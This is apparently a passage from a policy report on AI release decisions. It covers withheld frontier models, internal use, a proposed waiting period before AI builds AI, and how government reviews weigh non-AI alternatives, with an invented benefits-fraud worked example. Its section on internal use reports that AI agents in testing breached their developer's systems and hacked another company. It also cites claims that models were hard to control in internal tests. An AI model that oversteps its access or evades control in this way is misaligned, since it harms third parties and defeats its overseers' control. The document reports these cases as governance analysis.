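A second unsafe model can add risk even when one already exists. It may be cheaper or easier to use, and it will still be available if the first developer repairs its safeguards. Relaxing the rules because of a rival's temporary mistake could therefore make the problem permanent, especially if the second developer publishes its model's weights.

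The comparison should depend on what attackers can do with the rival's model. A model with effective safeguards helps them less than an unprotected one with the same test scores. A competitor clause is easier to defend if the developer must publish evidence of what attackers can do with the rival's model before relaxing its own safeguards, and must restore them if the rival fixes the problem. Readers of a safety framework should check for these conditions, because a broad exception can undo a strict limit elsewhere in the document.

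### Models that developers withheld, delayed or restricted

Nobody appears to have counted how often developers discuss withholding a model when they publish a release decision. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared the safety tests of eight developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described human or expert baselines for their biological tests. This suggests that many developers publish too little to support a choice between releasing a model and withholding it.

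Several cases from 2026 show that models do not always go straight to general release:

| Date | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's two most advanced models | The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw them until July 1 |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited the initial release at the government's request |
| August | OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI slowed the release because of possible critical cyber abilities |
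| August | Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic used it internally and had no plans to release it |
| September | OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI planned a broad release, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers |
| November | Anthropic's next model | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training by at least six weeks |

The list is probably incomplete, because a developer can shelve a model without telling anyone. Calculating how often developers decide against release would also require knowing how many models they considered releasing.

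The two government cases come from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Government decisions about access had already divided the technology industry in June. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned that developers might game any benchmarks the rules relied on.

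OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a developer changing its plans because of a model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes new safety practices that OpenAI introduced after finding that Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, by contrast, said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

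Model 2 is weaker evidence of caution. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that this was one of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, even though the public could not use it.

### Internal use as an alternative to release

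By November, some people in the industry wanted to keep all future frontier models inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen sources described models far stronger than the public ones and said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

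The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but the sources are anonymous and the report includes no test results or staff survey, so readers can't tell how common these fears are or how close the companies are to solving the problem. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility covers training and its own use of models as well as release.

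Recent incidents support Anthropic's point. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems and hacked into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from using it for an attack, unless someone steals it, but the model can still take harmful actions itself. A model that writes a company's code may also have access to more sensitive systems than one that answers the public's questions.

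An organisation that chooses to use a new model internally should review that use as a form of deployment. The baseline for that review is the same work done by staff with the previous model. If the new model speeds up research only slightly but is much harder to control, the organisation may do better to keep using the previous one.

Internal use can still benefit the public. For example, if a company used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof, everyone could use it. Internal use is less helpful to people who need the model itself, such as a hospital with patient records that it can't share. It also gives a few companies sole control over who benefits.

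### Lost benefits and the argument that others will release anyway

Withholding a useful model also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model would bring such a cure forward by a year, many people could die because of a year's delay. But an estimate of the harm from withholding the model should count only what it adds to the tools researchers already have, just as an estimate of the risk from releasing it should count only what it adds for attackers.

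Developers also argue that withholding a model achieves little if a rival will release a similar one. Some evidence supports this. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that when the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in early 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic, within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, so Anthropic's refusal may still have affected the terms.

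A developer that discounts the risks of release because a rival will release a similar model anyway has to discount the benefits too. Suppose a developer is considering withholding a model for a year, and a rival will release an equivalent one in three months. Withholding would prevent only three months of extra misuse and deprive the public of only three months of benefits. If there is a 50% chance that the rival won't release its model that year, both figures rise to an average of 7.5 months.

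The prediction that other companies will release their models can also be self-fulfilling. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If each company releases its model because it expects the others to, they will all be right. An agreement or law that applied to every developer could remove that reason for releasing.

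### Amodei's proposed waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation including limits on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After training a new frontier model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research inside the company. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

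Restrictions on public release don't address the danger that a company could use an unreleased model to build a stronger one before anyone understands the first. The proposed waiting period would give evaluators time to look for problems.

Waiting before using each new AI model would slow progress by much less than the length of the wait might suggest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated such waits using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait for each new AI model delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by only about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

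Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the forecast is roughly right, a waiting period alone would not provide that much time. But the forecast estimates only the length of the delay, and even two months could be valuable if testers used them to find a serious fault before the model helped design its successor.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and calls for a complete stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

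Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. For him, the likely alternative to continued development is that a rival state takes the lead, while for Lifland it is a negotiated slowdown that includes China. If China refused any agreement, a long pause by the US alone could lose it the lead without preventing the danger. Under Lifland's plan, the US would resume development if the talks failed, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

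## Making non-deployment a real option in a deployment review

A hospital or public agency that decides against an AI system can usually keep using its existing method. Official rules often require it to consider alternatives before deploying one, but few require it to test them, and even fewer require it to choose an alternative that performs better than the AI system.

### What official rules require

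Australia has one of the clearest requirements. Under question 2.3 of its government's AI impact assessment tool, officials must identify non-AI alternatives that could solve the same problem. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) explains that these may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. Officials must also support the expected benefits of AI with measurements or a written analysis, and consider whether AI suits the task better than the alternatives.

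An official who finds a medium or high risk must complete a full assessment, change the project until the risks are low, or decide not to proceed. But nothing obliges an agency to refuse a low-risk system when a checklist would do the job better. It is too early to judge how agencies apply the tool. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set June 15, 2026 as the start date for the first new requirement and December for the rest.

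US federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies mainly to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must describe its expected benefits "as compared to existing agency processes", with measurements or a written analysis. The agency must also consider the effects of not using AI. Existing practice is therefore a required baseline, but the agency does not have to look for a third option, such as a simple rule.

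Earlier federal documents were more explicit about the option of not deploying. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the rules back to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which recommended using existing human performance as the minimum standard and treating "not deploying" as a possible result of testing. A 2024 memorandum told agencies not to use an AI system unless tests showed that it would achieve its expected benefits and that its risks were under control. The 2025 version still requires testing, and agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply with the required practices, but it omits the instruction about test results.

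The 2025 memorandum still appears to be in force, since OMB's list of memoranda runs to June 24, 2026 and includes no replacement. But agencies can avoid the comparison if a system does not count as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that, according to the government's personnel office, AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is unlikely to need the stricter review. That may be a fair reading when people make the real decision, but an agency that relies on it doesn't have to show that the AI improves on its existing way of evaluating applicants.

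The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 version advises organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they manage risks, and to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) criticises the framework for concentrating on risk and neglecting cost, benefit and whether AI suits the task. This is slightly harsh, because the framework does cover benefits and costs. However, it provides no method for comparing AI with the alternatives.

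UK public bodies publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. The government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, apparently an early version, has a field for non-algorithmic alternatives or a description of how the organisation previously made the decision, to be completed only "where applicable". A record informs the public about a tool and is not a procedure for approving it, so an organisation could list alternatives without having tested them.

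Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess how certain high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be affected, the risks to those people, human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong, but they do not have to mention alternatives. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, which were originally due to start in August 2026.

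Virginia has a stronger rule than any of these. According to Srinivasan and Laird, its state agencies may use AI only if they determine that it is the best of several solutions, and they must analyse the costs and benefits of the others.

| Rule | Must reviewers name alternatives? | Must they compare them using evidence? | Can an alternative win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's assessment tool | Yes, briefly | Partly: measurements or a written analysis | Yes, but the agency can ignore a better one |
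| NIST framework | Recommended | No set method | Yes, but the framework is voluntary |
| US federal memorandum | Only existing processes | Yes, for high-impact AI | No rule requires the better option to win |
| UK transparency record | Where applicable | No | The record is not part of an approval decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | No | No | Not addressed |
| Virginia's AI standard | Yes | Yes, on costs and benefits | Yes, AI must be the best option |

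### How often reviews consider alternatives

Nobody appears to have counted how often deployment reviews compare an AI system with non-AI alternatives, or how often they end in refusal. The wording of a review form doesn't show how often either happens, because officials can leave a field blank or fill it with a single sentence.

Researchers could start with published records. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* collects 136 UK records from 73 public bodies, and researchers could count how many name an alternative and how many give evidence about it. Canada also publishes its assessments, and US agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024.

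The quality of the US reports varied widely. Friedler and Selbst found that the Justice Department had listed 240 uses, 140 of which affected people's safety or rights. The department gave the key risks as "None" for every system in operation that it had to assess. These systems included ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector well known for inaccuracy and false alerts.

The Department of Veterans Affairs obtained extensions for almost all of its 145 AI uses that affected safety or rights, but it wrote thorough assessments for the systems without extensions. One of these systems predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide. The department acknowledged that the programme might take up clinicians' time that would do more good elsewhere, and that better suicide prevention in other services could reduce the need for it. Reviewers need both points because they concern what would happen without the system.

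Even a complete count of these records would miss many refusals, because a register of AI tools is unlikely to include a project that an agency rejected before building anything. Srinivasan and Laird recommend publishing the reasoning whenever an agency goes ahead with AI, but they treat publishing a decision against it as optional. An opinion article in Computer Weekly cites reports that officials quietly shelved AI pilots for the UK welfare system. If agencies don't publish such decisions, others may repeat the same failed projects.

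### Grading the comparison

An outside reviewer could grade how well an organisation has considered alternatives. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a rubric with separate grades for what the organisation did and what its evidence supports:

| Grade | What the organisation considered | Evidence that the AI is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | Neither its existing method nor simpler options | No reason to think it beats the existing method |
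| 2. Basic | Its existing method | Some reason to think it beats the existing method |
| 3. Intermediate | Its existing method and some simple non-AI options, in limited depth | Strong reason for the existing method, some reason for simple options |
| 4. Industry-leading | Enough non-AI options, in great depth | Strong reason for both |

The separate grades are useful because a team can study five alternatives carefully and still find no evidence that AI is better. The US memorandum requires a comparison only with existing processes, which roughly matches the second row. An agency would need to look at a simple rule or a change in staffing to reach the third row.

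The rubric has weaknesses as a basis for refusing deployment. Grades 2 and above require reasons to believe the AI is better on all key dimensions, such as speed and scale, but a slower system can be worth using if it is much more accurate. "Strong reason" is also open to interpretation. And the rubric gives every category equal weight, so the comparison with alternatives counts no more than good record-keeping.

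Kim and colleagues have tried the rubric on only two systems. One expert interviewed for the study could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review, partly because internal teams know the business better. Without a legal requirement, the organisations that most need such a review may be the least likely to ask for one.

AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments* describes a different goal, "to triage rather than block AI systems", so that the riskiest ones get the most attention. This makes sense for an organisation that has to assess dozens of products, since a tool that tidies meeting notes doesn't need the same review as one that decides who gets housing.

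An organisation can use triage to decide how closely to examine a system, but it still needs a way to refuse the system afterwards. Triage by risk can also let through systems that are harmless but useless. If an agency buys 50 low-risk tools that each do slightly worse than a spreadsheet, reviewers won't see cause for alarm in any one of them, but the agency will have wasted a lot of money.

### What makes refusal difficult

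Many reviews start after the organisation has committed to the system. OMB requires an impact assessment before deployment, but by then an agency may have spent a year building the system or signed a contract for it. Refusing to deploy it then means admitting that the money was wasted. Australia's rules are better on this point, since the APS Academy, which trains the country's public servants, tells them to do the assessment during the design phase.

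San José, California, began its review while a pilot was already running. In 2023, the city council told staff to find out whether computer vision could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle and used the images to train companies' software to detect potholes, illegal dumping, tents, and vehicles that people were living in. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe how their team at the research institute Data & Society consulted residents about the pilot. Many feared that the city would use the technology to punish homeless people instead of helping them.

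The Guardian published a front-page article about the pilot, and the public reacted angrily. The city then dropped its plan to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety. Young and Kneese believe the article did more than their assessment to cause this change, and note that such assessments rarely include any way to make an organisation act on the findings.

The assessment still mattered because residents had named road safety as a priority during it, which gave the city another use for the cameras once publicity had made the original plan unattractive. City staff also thought that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the concerns in the article. But San José only narrowed its project, so the case does not show that an assessment or a newspaper article can stop a project.

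Some organisations do abandon a system after spending money on it. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), Guo, Geiger and Braun describe a model meant to identify welfare applications worth investigating. Amsterdam spent years trying to make it fair, then abandoned it after a 2023 pilot in which it was biased and did no better than caseworkers. A late review can therefore still lead to a decision not to deploy if it compares the system with the people who currently do the work. An earlier comparison might have led to the same decision for less money.

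The people who want the system often write the assessment. In Australia, the assessing officer can be a project officer from the team that will use the AI, although a second official must approve the result. OMB requires a reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, but the reviewer cannot refuse approval. Self-assessment can reveal little, as the Justice Department's assessments suggest, but the Department of Veterans Affairs has been frank about its own systems. An independent reviewer is therefore a useful precaution, especially where managers have promised their superiors an AI project.

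Alternatives are also less likely to have an advocate. A vendor will demonstrate its AI product, but a shorter application form has no vendor to promote it. Government policy can add to the imbalance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) aims for "accelerated and sustainable adoption". Chief AI officers also have duties to manage risk, but neither document creates an equivalent advocate for non-AI methods.

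One system Kim and colleagues examined was a tool that a large company built to label business documents. An employee attributed the project to the company's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. The developers had not consulted the intended users properly, the tool was poorly received in testing, and the company never deployed it. If someone had spoken for the staff who label documents, the company might have learned before building the tool that those staff did not want it.

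Reviewers can choose only among options that the review's sponsor has the authority and budget to adopt. In San José, residents proposed alternatives, talking about high rents, long waiting lists for shelters and the lack of support for homeless people. More shelter places might have reduced the number of people living in vehicles, but the reviewers of object-detection software could not decide to pay for them.

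If no one has decided in advance which results would stop a deployment, its sponsor can usually respond to bad results by proposing more training data or another pilot. Srinivasan and Laird recommend that agencies adopt "no-go criteria". Kim and colleagues make a related suggestion in their rubric, which prompts the team to consider at the start how much better the AI has to be for anyone to use it.

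Public bodies have dropped many systems without such criteria, but often only after the systems caused harm. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, covers 61 systems that were cancelled or paused. The reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, and criticism from journalists and campaigners. In 2020, North Tyneside council in England dropped a tool for checking benefit claims after it wrongly rated low-risk claims as high-risk and delayed payments. A list of cancelled systems can't show what share of their systems governments cancel, and it may overrepresent scandals because they are easier to find.

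Hospitals provide some evidence that a review can stop or delay a system before it reaches patients. Stanford Health Care uses FURM assessments to examine whether proposed AI systems are fair, useful and reliable. Its staff simulate how much a model would help given the number of clinicians available to act on its output, estimate the costs, and interview the people affected about ethical problems. *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes six assessments. Two of the systems then moved on to planning and implementation. The other four may include delays as well as refusals, and six is too few to estimate a typical rate. But if a hospital publishes all its assessments, including those of systems it did not adopt, others can calculate how often its reviews lead to adoption.

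### The "no action" alternative in environmental law

For decades, US environmental law has required federal agencies to consider doing nothing. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency that plans a major project, such as a dam, has to study its environmental effects and compare it with other options, including "no action", which here means not building the dam.

The detailed requirements were in regulations that the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in 2025, but Congress had already added the no-action alternative to the National Environmental Policy Act in 2023. The law regulates only the process, so an agency that has studied the alternatives properly can still choose the most damaging one. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what such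 studies cover.

Critics complain that "no action" often becomes a formality. An agency can define the purpose of a project so narrowly that only its preferred option achieves it. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), for example, a federal appeals court rejected a study of a proposed dam because the Corps had assumed that two communities needed to get their water from a single source, and so had ruled out supplying them separately before comparing the options.

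If an AI review states its purpose as "to use AI to process applications faster", no alternative without AI can meet it. To avoid this, officials following Australia's guidance describe the problem without mentioning AI or how they plan to solve it. A problem statement such as "Applicants wait 12 weeks for a decision" lets reviewers consider hiring staff, simplifying the form or doing nothing.

A no-action alternative should also describe what would happen without the deployment, which may differ from the present in ways that could change the decision. The Council on Environmental Quality explained in 1981 guidance that if refusing a project would predictably lead other people to act, the study should include the consequences. If a local council refuses to buy an AI writing assistant, some of its staff may paste confidential letters into a chatbot on their own phones. If the council already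 plans to replace its old software next year, the work may get faster without AI.

Environmental review also lets outsiders argue for alternatives. Agencies have traditionally published drafts of their larger studies, so opponents of a project could point out options the agency had missed. An organisation reviewing an AI system could give outsiders the same chance by publishing its list of options before signing a contract.

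### A worked review of a benefits-fraud model

Suppose a state agency handles 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which about 3,000 are fraudulent. Caseworkers choose 5,000 claims to investigate and find 600 of the fraudulent ones. A vendor offers an AI model that would choose the 5,000 claims instead, for $400,000 a year. These figures are invented.

Mistakes in this area can hurt many people. Srinivasan and Laird describe how California used an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system led the state to reject 1.1 million claims, most of them genuine.

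The agency first describes the problem without mentioning AI: it misses most fraud, and 88% of the people it investigates are honest. It then lists five options, including a simple rule that compares the income on each claim with employers' payroll records and selects the claims with the largest differences. Each investigation costs $100, and each fraud found saves an average of $2,000.

| Option | Extra cost per year | Claims investigated | Frauds found | Honest people investigated | Net saving compared with now |
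|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | 5,000 | 600 | 4,400 | $0 |
| More caseworkers | $400,000 | 9,000 | 920 | 8,080 | $240,000 |
| Payroll rule | $50,000 | 5,000 | 850 | 4,150 | $450,000 |
| AI model | $400,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | $400,000 |
| Random checks only | $0 | 5,000 | 150 | 4,850 | −$900,000 |

If the agency compared the AI only with its current practice, it would buy the AI, which finds 400 more frauds and saves $400,000. The payroll rule saves $50,000 more than the AI, but the AI would spare 150 more honest people an investigation. The table also undervalues caseworkers because it omits other benefits of their work. They may correct honest mistakes and find people who are receiving too little, so the agency should record these results too.

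These figures are forecasts, and the agency needs evidence for each of them. It runs a pilot for a year:

- The AI and the payroll rule each choose 2,600 claims from the same pool. Investigators don't know which method chose a claim, and they investigate a claim only once if both methods chose it.
- The agency investigates 1,000 claims chosen at random.
- Temporary staff investigate another 1,000 claims chosen by caseworkers. Half are claims the caseworkers would normally investigate, and half are the next ones on their list, which show what more caseworkers would find.

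If the AI and the payroll rule agree on half their choices, testing both takes 3,900 investigations. The random checks bring the total to 4,900, which is within the usual 5,000. The temporary staff cost another $100,000. A pilot of this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between finding fraud in 17% of investigations and finding it in 20%.

Random checks are a poor way to catch fraud, but the agency needs them to interpret its other evidence. Without them, it knows only about fraud in claims that someone already found suspicious, and a model trained on those cases may just learn the caseworkers' habits. If 30 of the 1,000 random claims are fraudulent, the true rate is probably between 2.1% and 4.3%. The agency can use that range to estimate how much fraud every method misses.

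Before the pilot starts, the agency writes down its stopping rule. It values sparing an honest person an investigation at $100. Each extra fraud the AI finds also means one fewer honest person investigated, so it is worth $2,100 in total. The AI costs $350,000 a year more than the payroll rule, so it has to find at least 167 more frauds a year, or about 3.3 more per 100 investigations. The agency will refuse the AI if it finds fewer, or if honest people in any group the agency monitors are more than 1.25 times as likely to be investigated as they would be under the payroll rule. The pilot ends at once if anyone loses a payment because of the AI's choice alone.

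The agency also lets the director of claimant services decide whether to deploy the AI. The director does not run the fraud programme, and their budget does not depend on it. The head of the fraud programme presents the case for the AI, and a senior caseworker with the same access to the data presents the case for the alternatives. The contract with the vendor covers only the pilot, so the agency can refuse to deploy without penalty. If the head of the agency overrules the director, they must publish their reasons.

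In the pilot, the AI finds fraud in 20% of its investigations and the payroll rule in 17%. The difference of 3 frauds per 100 investigations is below the 3.3 the agency required, so the director rejects the AI and adopts the payroll rule. The AI's true advantage could be a little above the threshold, but the agency loses little by waiting, since the rule already finds 250 more frauds a year than the caseworkers did.

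The payroll rule needs its own safeguards. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so a federal agency could adopt such a rule without the review it would need for the AI. But simple rules can also do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, and unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The agency should let claimants explain a mismatch before it stops a payment, and check the rule's errors the same way it checks the AI's.

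The director sets a date 12 months later for reconsidering the decision. The agency will reconsider it sooner if the vendor cuts its price below $365,000, because the AI would then be the better choice even if it performed no better than in the pilot. A vendor with a new model can first test it on the 1,000 random claims, although these contain too few frauds for more than a rough check. Approval of the payroll rule expires on the same date, so the agency will also have to compare the rule with the alternatives again.
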